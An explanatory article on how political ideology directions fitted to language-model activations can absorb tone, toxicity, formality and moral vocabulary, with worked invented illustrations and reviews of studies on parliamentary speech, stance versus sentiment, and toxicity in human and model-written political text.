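# Separating ideology directions from sentiment, toxicity and style in language models

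## What is an ideology direction, and how can tone become part of one?

An ideology direction is a direction in the space of numbers a language model computes internally, along which texts, or the speakers the model imitates, are ordered from politically left to right. Researchers find one by comparing the model's numbers for left-wing and right-wing material. They then use it to estimate a text's political position or to shift the model's own writing left or right. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, fitted such directions for the liberal–conservative axis of American politics. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, fitted separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions.

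In a given collection of left-wing and right-wing texts, one side may complain more, insult more, write more formally or use different moral words. The fitting procedure uses any difference that separates the two sides, so the resulting direction may partly represent complaint or insult. Someone who scores speeches with it could then rate one as further right merely because the speaker was angry. Few studies have checked how often this happens, though the mechanism is simple enough to derive by hand.

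### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a list of numbers, and revise that list in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens into the current one. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each token's list has 4,096 numbers as it passes between layers.

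An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at a given layer or attention head. It depends on context as well as on the word. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of someone who answers "Not too bad actually" when asked how they are. A fixed vector for "bad" would be misleading here, but an activation can reflect the cheerful reply around the word. Hu and colleagues use the activation of the last token in each statement because it draws on all the tokens before it.

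A direction is a vector in this same space. The score of an activation on a direction is their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A score is meaningful only if the model stores the property being measured at least roughly along a straight line. Braun distinguishes a weak form of this assumption (some properties are stored approximately this way) from a strong form (all or nearly all are). Braun judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but work on ideology directions needs only the weak form.

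### Fitting a direction

The simplest method is the mean-difference direction. Average the activations of the right-wing texts, average those of the left-wing texts, and subtract:

d = μ_R − μ_L

Computing the direction by subtraction requires no training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when the texts come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair share. Matching on topic therefore removes topic from the direction, but any systematic difference between the texts remains, intended or not.

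The other usual method is a linear probe, a model trained to predict a label from activations. For a two-way label such as left or right, researchers mostly use logistic regression. For a graded label, Kim and colleagues use ridge regression, which chooses the weight vector θ that minimizes

Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where xᵢ is the activation for lawmaker i and yᵢ is that lawmaker's position on a left-right scale. The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Such a penalty, called regularization, guards against overfitting when the examples are few and the numbers in each activation many and intercorrelated. After training, the weight vector θ serves as the direction.

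Logistic regression and the mean difference are closely related. If the activations for each side are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, then with unlimited data logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ_R − μ_L), a standard result that *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) restates. This is the mean difference with less weight on dimensions along which texts on the same side vary a lot. If activations within each side vary equally in every direction, the two methods give the same direction.

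### Reading and steering

Reading means using scores to estimate how far left or right a text lies. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it generates text, so that h becomes h + αd. The sign of α determines which way the activations move along d, and its magnitude determines how far.

A direction that classifies text accurately may still steer a model poorly. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) explains this geometrically, saying that classification calls for the direction perpendicular to the boundary between two classes, while steering calls for the displacement that moves a member of one class to the other. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found a large gap between classification and steering performance in practice, though for directions that separate true from false statements, not for ideology. Marks and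 Tegmark fitted directions in Llama-2-13B to statements about cities, then added them while the model judged Spanish–English translations. The mean-difference and logistic-regression directions classified those translations about equally well, but their steering effects were 0.77 and 0.13 respectively, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones.

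### Stance, ideology and party

Stance, ideology and party membership are easy to confuse. A stance is a position for or against a specific target, such as a carbon tax. An ideology is a pattern of stances across many issues. Party membership is an affiliation, which a person can keep while disagreeing with half the party's platform.

The label determines which of these a direction could capture. Kim and colleagues use DW-NOMINATE, a scale of US lawmakers' positions estimated from their votes on bills. Its first dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), so it can separate moderates from more extreme members of the same party, which a party label cannot. But over recent decades, American partisans' party identity and policy preferences have increasingly aligned along one axis. In a legislature sorted this way, a direction that mostly tracks party would still order lawmakers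 rather well.

Elsewhere, the stances go together less consistently. Hu and colleagues cite France's National Front as a reason to fit economic and social directions separately. The party is commonly described as far right, but its economic policies lean left. A single left-right direction would average such a party's positions, and it isn't obvious what that average means.

### The correlates

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, whatever its target. "It is a disgrace that they scrapped the carbon tax" has negative sentiment but a stance in favour of the tax.

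Toxicity is language that readers find rude, insulting or threatening. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier trained on human ratings. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), for example, uses a toxicity model called Detoxify to measure incivility. Detoxify's training labels give the fraction of raters who considered a comment toxic. The study chose a version designed not to score a comment higher merely because it mentions Muslims or gay people. Toxicity classifiers are known to make this error, which is a problem when the comments are political.

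Formality is how much a text reads like an official letter, with full sentences and impersonal phrasing, rather than a text message, with slang, contractions and exclamation marks. Readers can infer little from it about what the writer wants done.

Moral-foundations vocabulary is the set of words that appeal to particular moral concerns, which in the common version of the theory are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The older way to measure it is to count words from a dictionary. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) instead uses MoralBERT, a set of models fine-tuned to detect moral rhetoric, to give each post ten scores between 0 and 1. Of the four correlates, this one is the most plausibly part of ideology itself, since an appeal to authority can be part of a conservative position as well as a way of presenting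 it.

For someone who wants to measure ideology, a correlate that should not form part of the measure is a nuisance attribute.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists had the same problem with their tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new measure needs evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other, independent measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that it does not merely track a different construct. A measure can fail because it correlates too weakly with a test of the same construct or too strongly with a test of a different one.

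Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states) correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The data therefore gave no reason to think the social intelligence test measured a separate ability. Campbell and Fiske proposed putting all such correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix that their paper is named after.

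For an ideology direction, convergent evidence would be agreement between its scores and either voting records or expert ratings of newspapers. Discriminant evidence would be a low correlation with sentiment or toxicity among texts that take the same position. Convergent evidence is easier to collect, but it can mislead when the methods are not really independent. For example, two text-based measures that are both influenced by tone will agree partly because of tone.

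Campbell and Fiske add that what counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the test. A habit of agreeing with every question distorts the results of an attitude survey, but a psychologist studying acquiescence wants to measure that habit. Likewise, tone is a nuisance attribute only when the aim is to measure position.

### How tone enters a mean difference

The following illustration uses invented numbers throughout. Suppose a model stores exactly two things about a text, its political side and its tone, and stores them on separate axes:

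h = s·u + t·v

Here s is +1 for a right-wing text and −1 for a left-wing one, and t is +1 for a positive tone and −1 for a negative one. The vectors u and v are orthogonal, so the model represents political side and tone without any overlap. Let u have length 1 and v length 3, so that changing the tone moves the activation three times as far as changing the political side.

Now suppose that 70% of the right-wing texts and 40% of the left-wing texts in the training collection are negative. Average tone on the right is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and on the left 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The class averages follow:

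μ_R = u − 0.4v

μ_L = −u + 0.2v

d = μ_R − μ_L = 2u − 0.6v

Because v has length 3, the component of d along a unit-length tone axis is −0.6 × 3 = −1.8, and its component along the stance axis is 2. The length of d is √(2² + 1.8²), about 2.69, so its cosine with the stance axis is 2/2.69, or about 0.74. A cosine of 1 would mean d pointed purely along stance. Tone makes up about 45% of the squared length of d, even though its makers would call d an ideology direction.

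More generally, if the two sides differ by Δ in their share of negative texts, the cosine is 1/√(1 + (Δ‖v‖)²). If Δ = 0, the direction contains no tone, however strongly the model represents it. If Δ = 0.3 and the tone axis is as long as the stance axis, the cosine would be 0.96. Tone distorts the direction much only when the collection is skewed and the model represents tone strongly.

A cosine of 0.74 may sound tolerable. The scores look worse, because the length of v counts twice, once in the direction and again in every activation that someone projects onto it. The score of a text is h·d = 2s − 5.4t, which gives the following order:

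| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| right-wing, negative tone | +7.4 |
| left-wing, negative tone | +3.4 |
| right-wing, positive tone | −3.4 |
| left-wing, positive tone | −7.4 |

The left-wing complaint scores higher than the cheerful right-wing text. Splitting the texts at zero sorts them by tone alone, but still gets the politics right 65% of the time if the collection has equal numbers from each side. Across that collection, the score correlates at 0.58 with political side and at −0.95 with tone. A researcher might well report the first correlation as a success, but by Campbell and Fiske's standard the second disqualifies the score as a measure of ideology.

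Each time d is used to steer the model to the right, it moves an activation by 2 along stance and by 1.8 towards negativity, so the model should write text that is angrier as well as more conservative.

The algebra doesn't tie negativity to the right. Swapping the 70% and the 40% changes the direction to 2u + 0.6v. Its cosine with stance is still 0.74, but now the cheerful texts score as too right-wing. The collection determines which way the skew runs and how large it is.

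### How a probe picks up the same correlation

In the illustration, side alone predicts the label perfectly, so a probe trained without a penalty doesn't have to use tone. But training can use any cue that lowers the prediction error, and a penalty on large weights favors cues that work with small ones. Tone is such a cue, because it predicts side better than chance and its axis is long, so even a small weight on it shifts the prediction a good deal.

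*High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (2019) gives the closed form for this type of probe. Up to scale, the weight vector is (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_R − μ_L), where Σ is the covariance within each side and I is the identity matrix. In the illustration, texts on the same side do not vary along the stance axis, and their variance along the tone axis averages 8.1. The weight on stance is therefore proportional to 2/λ, and the weight on tone to −1.8/(8.1 + λ). The table below shows these weights for several values of the penalty λ. Its last two columns give scores scaled so that stance alone would contribute +1 or −1.

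| Penalty λ | Cosine with stance | Right-wing, positive tone | Left-wing, negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.995 | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| 8 | 0.91 | −0.34 | +0.34 |
| very large | 0.74 | −1.70 | +1.70 |

As the penalty grows, the probe turns into the mean-difference direction, including its tone component. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about regularized discriminant analysis in general. The texts are already in the wrong order at a cosine of 0.91, which many people would accept as close enough. Real probes will follow the table only loosely. *RAPTOR* (2026), which analyses penalized logistic regression with many dimensions and limited data, predicts that the effect of the penalty need not be monotonic.

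Even without the penalty, a probe would still use tone, because a real model's activations represent political side with noise. In the formula above, noise of variance 1 in every dimension has exactly the same effect as a penalty of 1. When the political signal is noisy, tone adds information about the label, so a probe that ignored tone would predict less accurately.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlated property even when the intended property sits in its own dimensions and suffices for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes trained to leave the widest possible margin between two classes, which is also where unpenalized logistic regression ends up on separable data. Such a probe will put weight on the correlated property if that property separates the examples closest to the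 boundary. For example, if the borderline right-wing texts are angry and the borderline left-wing ones cheerful, tilting the probe towards tone widens the margin, so training will tilt it. A handful of texts can be enough. The four-text illustration avoids this problem because all its texts are equally close to the boundary and every combination of side and tone occurs. Kumar and colleagues had attributes such as gender and negation in mind, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of attribute.

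Marks and Tegmark found a case of this involving truth. They fitted directions to separate probable from improbable text, without using truth labels. On Spanish–English translations, where probability and truth correlate at 0.95, those directions classified true and false statements accurately. In Llama-2-13B, steering with the mean-difference version moved the model's verdicts on false statements 70% of the way to "true". On datasets where false statements tended to be more probable, probes trained the same way did worse than chance at telling true from false.

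## Why is negative language mistaken for ideology?

One political side often sounds more negative because of its circumstances, such as being out of government, rather than its beliefs. A classifier fitted to texts from such a period can then separate the sides by their negativity. The evidence below concerns human text and the labels that people or classifiers give it, not directions in activations, but fitting a direction to activations poses the same problem.

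### Attack and defence in the Canadian parliament

In *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010) tried to repeat an American result in which a classifier distinguished very liberal from very conservative senators with up to 94% accuracy. But 44 of the 50 senators in the original test set also appeared in the training data, so the classifier may have recognized individual speakers.

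Hirst and colleagues combined everything each Canadian member of parliament said between September 1997 and May 2000 into one document per member and counted the words in each, ignoring their order. They then trained a support vector machine, a widest-margin classifier of the kind Kumar and colleagues' proof covers, to separate the governing Liberals from members of the two conservative opposition parties. On members it had not seen, the classifier was right 96.9% of the time in the English record of question period, where calling everyone a Liberal would have been right 65.5% of the time. In ordinary debates it was right 83.3% of the time.

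Question period in Canada consists largely of hostile questions from the opposition to ministers, and the words that best distinguished the parties reflected this format. "Hon" and "member" marked Liberals, because ministers address a questioner as "the hon. member" for some district. "Why" and "prime" (from "Prime Minister") marked conservatives. When the researchers removed the 500 most frequent words, accuracy fell only to 92.9%. Some of the remaining distinguishing words concerned policy, such as "housing" for the Liberals and "taxpayer" for the conservatives. Others were words a government uses to praise its own work ("excellent", "progress") or an opposition uses to attack it ("failed", "resign", "mismanage").

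In this parliament, a classifier that recognized ideology and one that recognized attack would have given nearly the same answers. Telling them apart required a parliament where the parties had swapped roles. The researchers found one in 2006–2008, when the Conservatives governed and the Liberals were in opposition. They trained on each parliament and tested on the other. Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2014), in *Text to ideology or text to party status?*, give these accuracy figures for English text with the frequent words kept:

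| Trained on | Tested on | Question period | Debates | Always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 1997–2000 | 96.9% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| 2006–2008 | 2006–2008 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 55.8% |
| 1997–2000 | 2006–2008 | 43.3% | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| 2006–2008 | 1997–2000 | 34.5% | 36.2% | 65.5% |

The classifier worked well within either parliament, but it did worse than a constant guess across the change of government, even though some members sat in both parliaments, which should have helped it. The same happened in French and when the frequent words were removed.

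The classifier's accuracy was very close to what it would have scored by giving every member the label of whichever party was larger in the training parliament (44.2% in one direction and 34.5% in the other). If it had consistently mistaken Liberals for Conservatives and vice versa, its accuracy would have been much nearer zero. The test therefore shows that whatever separated the parties in one parliament was useless in the other, but the rest of the evidence is needed to conclude that this cue was party status.

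Some of the words that best distinguished Liberals from Conservatives in question period depended on which party governed. "Member", "we", "bloc" and "québécois" were among the ten strongest markers of Liberals while the Liberals governed, and of Conservatives once the Conservatives did. "Prime" marked the party in opposition.

In question period, positive emotion words also changed sides, marking the Liberals in the earlier parliament and the Conservatives in the later one. Someone who had seen only the earlier parliament might have concluded that liberals are generally more positive. Hirst and colleagues used a program that counts how many words in a text belong to categories such as positive and negative emotion. From those two counts alone, a classifier could tell the parties apart in question period with 80.5% accuracy in the earlier parliament (baseline 60.5%) and 73.1% in the later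 one (baseline 56.8%). In the later parliament's debates, a classifier using the two counts did no better than the baseline.

For the earlier parliament, the researchers also grouped the left-wing parties with the conservatives as a single opposition, which makes no ideological sense. Accuracy in question period hardly changed, falling from 96.9% to 95.6%. For the later parliament, they grouped the left-wing parties with the Liberals, which is more natural, but accuracy fell by ten points, a drop that neither party status nor ideology explains very well.

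One result suggests that the speeches did contain information about party apart from its role in government or opposition. When the researchers trained on both parliaments together, so that each party appeared in both roles, accuracy in question period was 81.7% for members who had sat in only one of the two parliaments (baseline 51.9%), but only 66.9% for members who had sat in both (baseline 64.0%). A classifier trained on a single parliament could separate the parties by role alone. Some of the information about party may have been specific to the period, since a word like "Mulroney" (the name of a former Conservative prime minister) can mark a party without expressing an ideology.

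The European Parliament offers a different comparison because it has no governing party for the others to attack. On speeches from 2000 to early 2010, a left–right classifier scored between 62.3% and 78.5%, depending on how much text each document contained, against a baseline of about 50%. Many of the words it relied on look ideological, such as "unions", "employees" and "equality" on the left and "competitiveness" and "prosperity" on the right. But members also often named their own groups, so "socialist" and "greens" helped too. Tone still mattered when the classifier had to tell five political groups apart. "Congratulations" and "proud" were among the markers of the centre-left group, and "shameful" and "needless" were among those of the centrists.

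### The same stance in either tone

Role reversal works because a party keeps most of its positions when it loses office, while its tone changes. (The same design could test an ideology direction.) Tone and position can also come apart within a single sentence. Here are two invented sentences about capping rents, a policy that the left more often supports:

- "Greedy landlords are throwing families onto the street, and parliament still refuses to cap rents."
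- "Our city has wonderful landlords, and I'm proud that parliament trusts them to set fair rents."

The first uses negative language but supports rent caps, while the second uses positive language but opposes them. Anyone who treats positive language as support and negative language as opposition will get both wrong.

The ideology direction from the earlier illustration misclassifies these sentences too. Its training collection had more negative texts on the right, and its score for a text is 2s − 5.4t, where s is the political side and t the tone. The first sentence is left-wing and negative (s = −1, t = −1), so it scores +3.4, which puts it on the right. The second scores −3.4. If the left had written more of the negative texts, the score would have been 2s + 5.4t, and the sentences would have scored −7.4 and +7.4. Both would then fall on the correct side, but mostly because of their tone,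 and testing the direction on sentences like these would not reveal the problem.

Mismatches between stance and sentiment are common in real political text. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) collected 4,163 tweets about five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and legal abortion. At least eight annotators per tweet judged whether its writer favoured or opposed the target. A few months later, at least five judged whether its language was positive or negative, without seeing the target.

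Mohammad and colleagues used both sets of labels to test how well a perfect sentiment classifier would detect stance. They treated the human sentiment labels as the classifier's output and, for each target, counted positive language as support or opposition, whichever worked better. They scored the results with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both wrong labels and missed cases. Averaged over the targets, perfect sentiment scored 53.1, compared with 40.1 for a baseline that always gave the most common stance and 58.0 for a simple classifier trained on stance labels. Sentiment helped a good deal with atheism, where it scored 65.8, but hardly at all with abortion, where it scored 41.3 and the baseline 40.3. It did worse than the baseline on climate change, but that figure is unreliable because only about 11 of the test tweets opposed the target.

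Negative language is mistaken for ideology partly because people often express a stance by talking about something else. For example, the tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" praises Bush, but a reader can infer that its writer probably opposes Donald Trump. Of the tweets against a target, 26.5% directed their opinion at someone or something else, compared with 5% of the tweets in favour. Predicting stance from perfect sentiment labels scored 61.0 on tweets that gave an opinion about the target itself and 30.0 on tweets that gave one about another entity.

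Protest movements produce the mismatch in another way, since their supporters are angry at whatever they are protesting against. Bestvater and Monroe (2023), in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, labelled 19,612 tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Trump administration, by hand for both tone and stance:

| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of the march | 13,242 | 3,723 |
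| Opposes the march | 494 | 2,153 |

Tone and stance correlate at 0.44, but 63% of the negative tweets express approval of the march. A sentiment classifier used to measure stance would count all of these tweets as opposition.

That error affects conclusions about ideology. Bestvater and Monroe took a new sample of about 1,500 authors, estimated how conservative each was from the accounts they followed, and used this to predict approval of the march. With human stance labels, the ideology coefficient in a logistic regression was −1.87, meaning conservatives were much less likely to approve. With approval labels from a sentiment dictionary, it was −0.35. Using sentiment to measure approval therefore hid most of the real relationship between ideology and approval, whereas in the Canadian speeches tone made a classifier look better at detecting ideology than it was.

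Even a trained sentiment classifier, which is less crude than a dictionary, predicted stance less well in the study than a classifier trained on stance. The study trained BERT, an early transformer model, once on sentiment and once on stance, using 7,146 survey answers that mentioned Trump. Respondents had said what about American politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried, so the question supplied the sentiment label, and separate approval ratings supplied the stance label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sentiment-trained version had an F-score of 0.875 at predicting sentiment but only 0.724 at predicting stance. The stance-trained version scored 0.854 on stance.

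In a third collection, of tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, supporters were angry about the allegations against him and the delay, and opponents were angry about him, so tone and stance correlated at only 0.03. The BERT model trained on sentiment scored 0.954 on sentiment but did little better than chance on stance, while the one trained on stance scored 0.938 on stance. Researchers therefore need to measure the correlation between tone and stance in each collection, including any they use to fit an ideology direction.

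### Sentiment toward partisan topics

A text can be positive about one topic and negative about another, and a single sentiment score averages the two. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, measured sentiment toward each topic separately and estimated how much that sentiment affects the ideology label annotators give an article.

The study used 9,830 articles from AllSides, an American site whose experts label news articles as left, center or right. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on expert labels also labelled the articles. The first two were used zero-shot, with instructions but no labelled examples. To measure sentiment, Llama-3.3-70B listed the people, organizations and concepts in each article and scored the article's sentiment toward each from −1 to +1. A second Llama model linked these entities to AllSides topic tags,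 giving a sentiment score for each topic. Every comparison used the same sentiment scores, and only the ideology labels differed.

A simple correlation between sentiment and label would mislead if, for instance, articles on some topic tended to be both more negative and more right-wing for unrelated reasons. Chatterjee used double machine learning to adjust for this. The method works as follows:

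1. Code the ideology label Y as 0 for left, 1 for center and 2 for right, and record which topics each article covers.
2. Train one model to predict the label from the topics covered, and others to predict the sentiment scores from the same information. Each article's predictions come from models trained on other articles, so that a model cannot simply memorize the answer.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values. This leaves the part of the label, and the part of the sentiment, that topic coverage doesn't explain.
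4. Regress the leftover label on the leftover sentiment scores, here for the 20 most common topics at once.

In symbols, the last step fits

Y − Ŷ = Σₖ θₖ(Fₖ − F̂ₖ) + ε

where Fₖ is sentiment toward topic k, the hats mark predictions from topic coverage, and ε is the remaining error. Each θₖ estimates how far the label moves when sentiment toward topic k rises by one standard deviation and sentiment toward the other topics stays fixed. A value of 1 would be a full category to the right.

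Six topics had a statistically significant effect under all four sets of labels:

| Topic | Experts | GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
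| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |

Warmer coverage of Trump or the Republican Party moved the label right, and warmer coverage of the other four moved it left. The effects were small. For experts, a one-standard-deviation change in sentiment toward Trump moved the label about 4% of the way from one category to the next. Elections, politics and presidential elections are three of the four most common topics, but sentiment toward them had no significant effect under any set of labels.

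Chatterjee reports that zero-shot models inflate these effects roughly two- to threefold compared with experts. In the table, this holds only for Trump, where the models' estimates are 2.0 and 2.5 times the experts'. For the other five topics, they are 1.1 to 1.5 times as large. Fine-tuning brought the Trump estimate almost back to the expert figure. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The result still matters when a language model labels the texts used to find an ideology direction, because labels that depend too heavily on warmth toward Trump would presumably produce a direction that does too.

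Accepting the word "cause" in the title requires considerable trust in the adjustment, because the study measured sentiment in existing articles and did not rewrite them to change only their sentiment toward Trump. A conservative outlet may praise Trump and also choose different stories and make different arguments, and annotators may be responding to the stories and arguments. The analysis adjusts for topic coverage but not for outlet, author or date. No human checked the sentiment scores. Llama-3.3-70B produced both those scores and one set of ideology labels. It did so in separate sessions, but any quirk in how it reads articles could still affect both and inflate the estimates based on its labels.

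### Overall tone and targeted sentiment

Overall tone is how positive a text is as a whole, while targeted sentiment is how positive it is toward a particular person, party or policy. The expert column shows that the two can relate to ideology very differently. If an article that discusses both Trump and Clinton becomes one standard deviation warmer toward both, the predicted label moves by 0.043 − 0.044 = −0.001, which is almost nothing, even though the article is clearly more positive. If it instead becomes one standard deviation warmer toward Trump and one colder toward Clinton, the label moves 0.043 + 0.044 = 0.087 to the right, even though the overall tone has hardly changed.

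The Canadian speeches fit this pattern. The parties swapped their overall tone when the government changed, but they remained opponents. "Liberals" was among the ten strongest markers of conservative members in question period both before and after the change. Word counts can't show what those members said about the Liberals, but it was presumably critical.

An ordinary sentiment classifier measures overall tone. If an ideology direction's scores were uncorrelated with the classifier's, that would be evidence against contamination by general negativity, but the direction could still mostly measure liking for one party's politicians. Whether to remove that liking is a separate question, because it may be part of ideology.

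## How do toxicity, formality and moral vocabulary vary with ideology?

Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, found that tweets by members of the US Congress became ruder but less negative between 2009 and 2019. Correcting an ideology direction for sentiment therefore may not correct it for toxicity. Formality and moral vocabulary also need their own measurements. To correct for any of these, a researcher needs to know how much left-wing and right-wing texts differ in it, and whether the difference is the same across collections of text. The evidence below comes from text written by people and by language models, not from directions in activations.

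### Toxicity among American politicians

Frimer and colleagues collected 1.3 million original tweets from 841 members of Congress and scored each with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The score, from 0 to 100, estimates the probability that a reader would find the text rude or disrespectful. The average score rose from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019. Most tweets were fairly polite throughout this period, and even Donald Trump's averaged only about 20.

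Toxicity in Congress rose most steeply among liberal Democrats, and reactions to Trump explained most of the difference between them and their colleagues. The gap between the parties therefore depended on the year, and it also depended on the speaker. Barack Obama's tweets averaged 13.4 throughout his presidency, while Trump's averaged 18.8 in 2017 and 23.0 in 2019. Comparing only the two presidents would suggest that toxicity is right-wing, even though it grew fastest on the left in Congress.

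Incivility rose on Twitter but did not rise, and may have fallen, in congressional floor debates between 1995 and 2020 and in presidential debates between 1976 and 2016. Frimer and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the platform's feedback. A tweet at the rudest end of the scale received about ten times as many retweets as one at the politest end, and members of Congress tended to write more rudely after their rude tweets had done well. A training collection built from widely shared tweets will therefore be ruder than what politicians typically write.

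Strong partisans were also ruder than moderates, a pattern that does not fit well with a single straight direction from left to right. If the far left and the far right are equally rude, the average difference between left and right contains no toxicity. But if a direction built from a skewed collection associates toxicity with the right, rudeness will correctly move far-right speakers further right but wrongly move far-left speakers towards the centre. Testing that direction only on Republicans would therefore make it seem that toxicity had improved it.

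### Toxicity in text by simulated partisans

Researchers can also fit an ideology direction to political text written by language models. Any association between that direction and toxicity then depends on how the model portrays partisans, which may differ from how partisans behave.

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied Chirper.ai, a social network on which every user is a language-model agent. Each agent normally starts with a short description of its personality, then posts, replies and follows others without human involvement. Hashemi and Macy selected 168,591 posts containing political terms and used GPT-4o mini to label 42,627 as liberal, 16,548 as conservative and 7,106 as moderate. They set the rest aside.

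The conservative posts scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the liberal ones on Perspective's measure of toxicity, and 0.80 higher than the moderate ones. If the scores were normally distributed, a random conservative post would score higher than a random liberal one about 63% of the time. The conservative posts also contained more anger, disgust and fear, and the liberal ones more optimism and joy.

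Some of this gap could come from the labelling. GPT-4o mini labelled the same text that Perspective scored, so it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous post conservative if the post was angry. Hashemi and Macy tried to reduce the labeller's bias by having the model classify each post three times, in the role of a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, and taking the majority answer. That wouldn't help if the model treats anger as a sign of conservatism in all three roles.

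*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo et al., 2025) had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families imitate 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. The models replied to the same tweets as the real users. About 5% of the human replies were toxic, meaning that Perspective scored them above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that received only the person's political leaning rarely wrote toxic replies. When they received the person's profile and 30 of their tweets, they wrote toxic replies more often, and the Gemini models did so more often than the real users. Nearly all the models also tended to write replies more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt.

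The models exaggerated other partisan markers too. Emojis appeared in about 13% of the human tweets and hashtags in about 4%, compared with over 49% of Mistral's replies. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in human ones. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. A direction fitted to such replies would probably contain more style than one fitted to human tweets, with left and right contributing unequally.

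### Errors in toxicity scores

All three studies used Perspective. Frimer and colleagues checked it against human judgements and found a correlation of 0.63 overall, 0.65 for Democratic raters and 0.58 for Republican raters. They concluded that its accuracy did not depend on the politics of the writer or the rater. But a correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variance in the human ratings unexplained, and these errors matter when comparing ideologies if they affect one side more than the other.

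Two of the study's examples show how a topic can affect a score. A Republican congressman's speech insulting a health bill as a "dead, rotten, stinking fish" scored 46.0. Another Republican's tweet accusing the governor of Virginia of "endorsing infanticide" scored 47.6. The tweet makes a serious accusation, but it is also about abortion, so we can't tell how much of its score comes from rudeness and how much from the word "infanticide".

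Some classifiers make the same type of error when they raise a comment's score merely because it mentions Muslims or gay people. If one party discusses these groups more, its texts will look more toxic even when they are polite. Dialect can have a similar effect, because the people whose ratings train a classifier may mistake ordinary words in an unfamiliar dialect for insults. In the United States, features of African American English could raise a text's score for this reason. Black Americans mostly vote for Democrats, so the error would make Democratic text look more toxic.

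If researchers fit a toxicity direction to a classifier's scores, the average difference between high-scoring and low-scoring texts will include whatever the classifier mistakes for toxicity, such as mentions of particular groups or features of a dialect. Removing that direction from an ideology direction could then also remove information about who is speaking and what they are discussing.

### Formality and reading difficulty

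People easily confuse formality with reading difficulty. Schoonvelde, Brosius and colleagues (2019), in *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate*, measured reading difficulty in 381,609 speeches by European politicians. They used the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

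The formula rewards long sentences and long words, and neither is the same thing as formality, as two invented examples show:

- "We regret the delay. We shall reply in due course." (grade 1.7)
- "Honestly I can't believe they're still arguing about this stupid pointless infrastructure thing when literally everybody already knows what's gonna happen." (grade 16.2)

The first could come from a government department, while the second is a rant. Punctuation also affects the grade. A speech with ten words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of 6.0, but if a transcriber joins every three sentences with semicolons, the grade rises to 13.8. Schoonvelde and colleagues compared politicians only within countries, which reduces this problem as long as a parliament's transcribers punctuate both sides' speeches in the same way.

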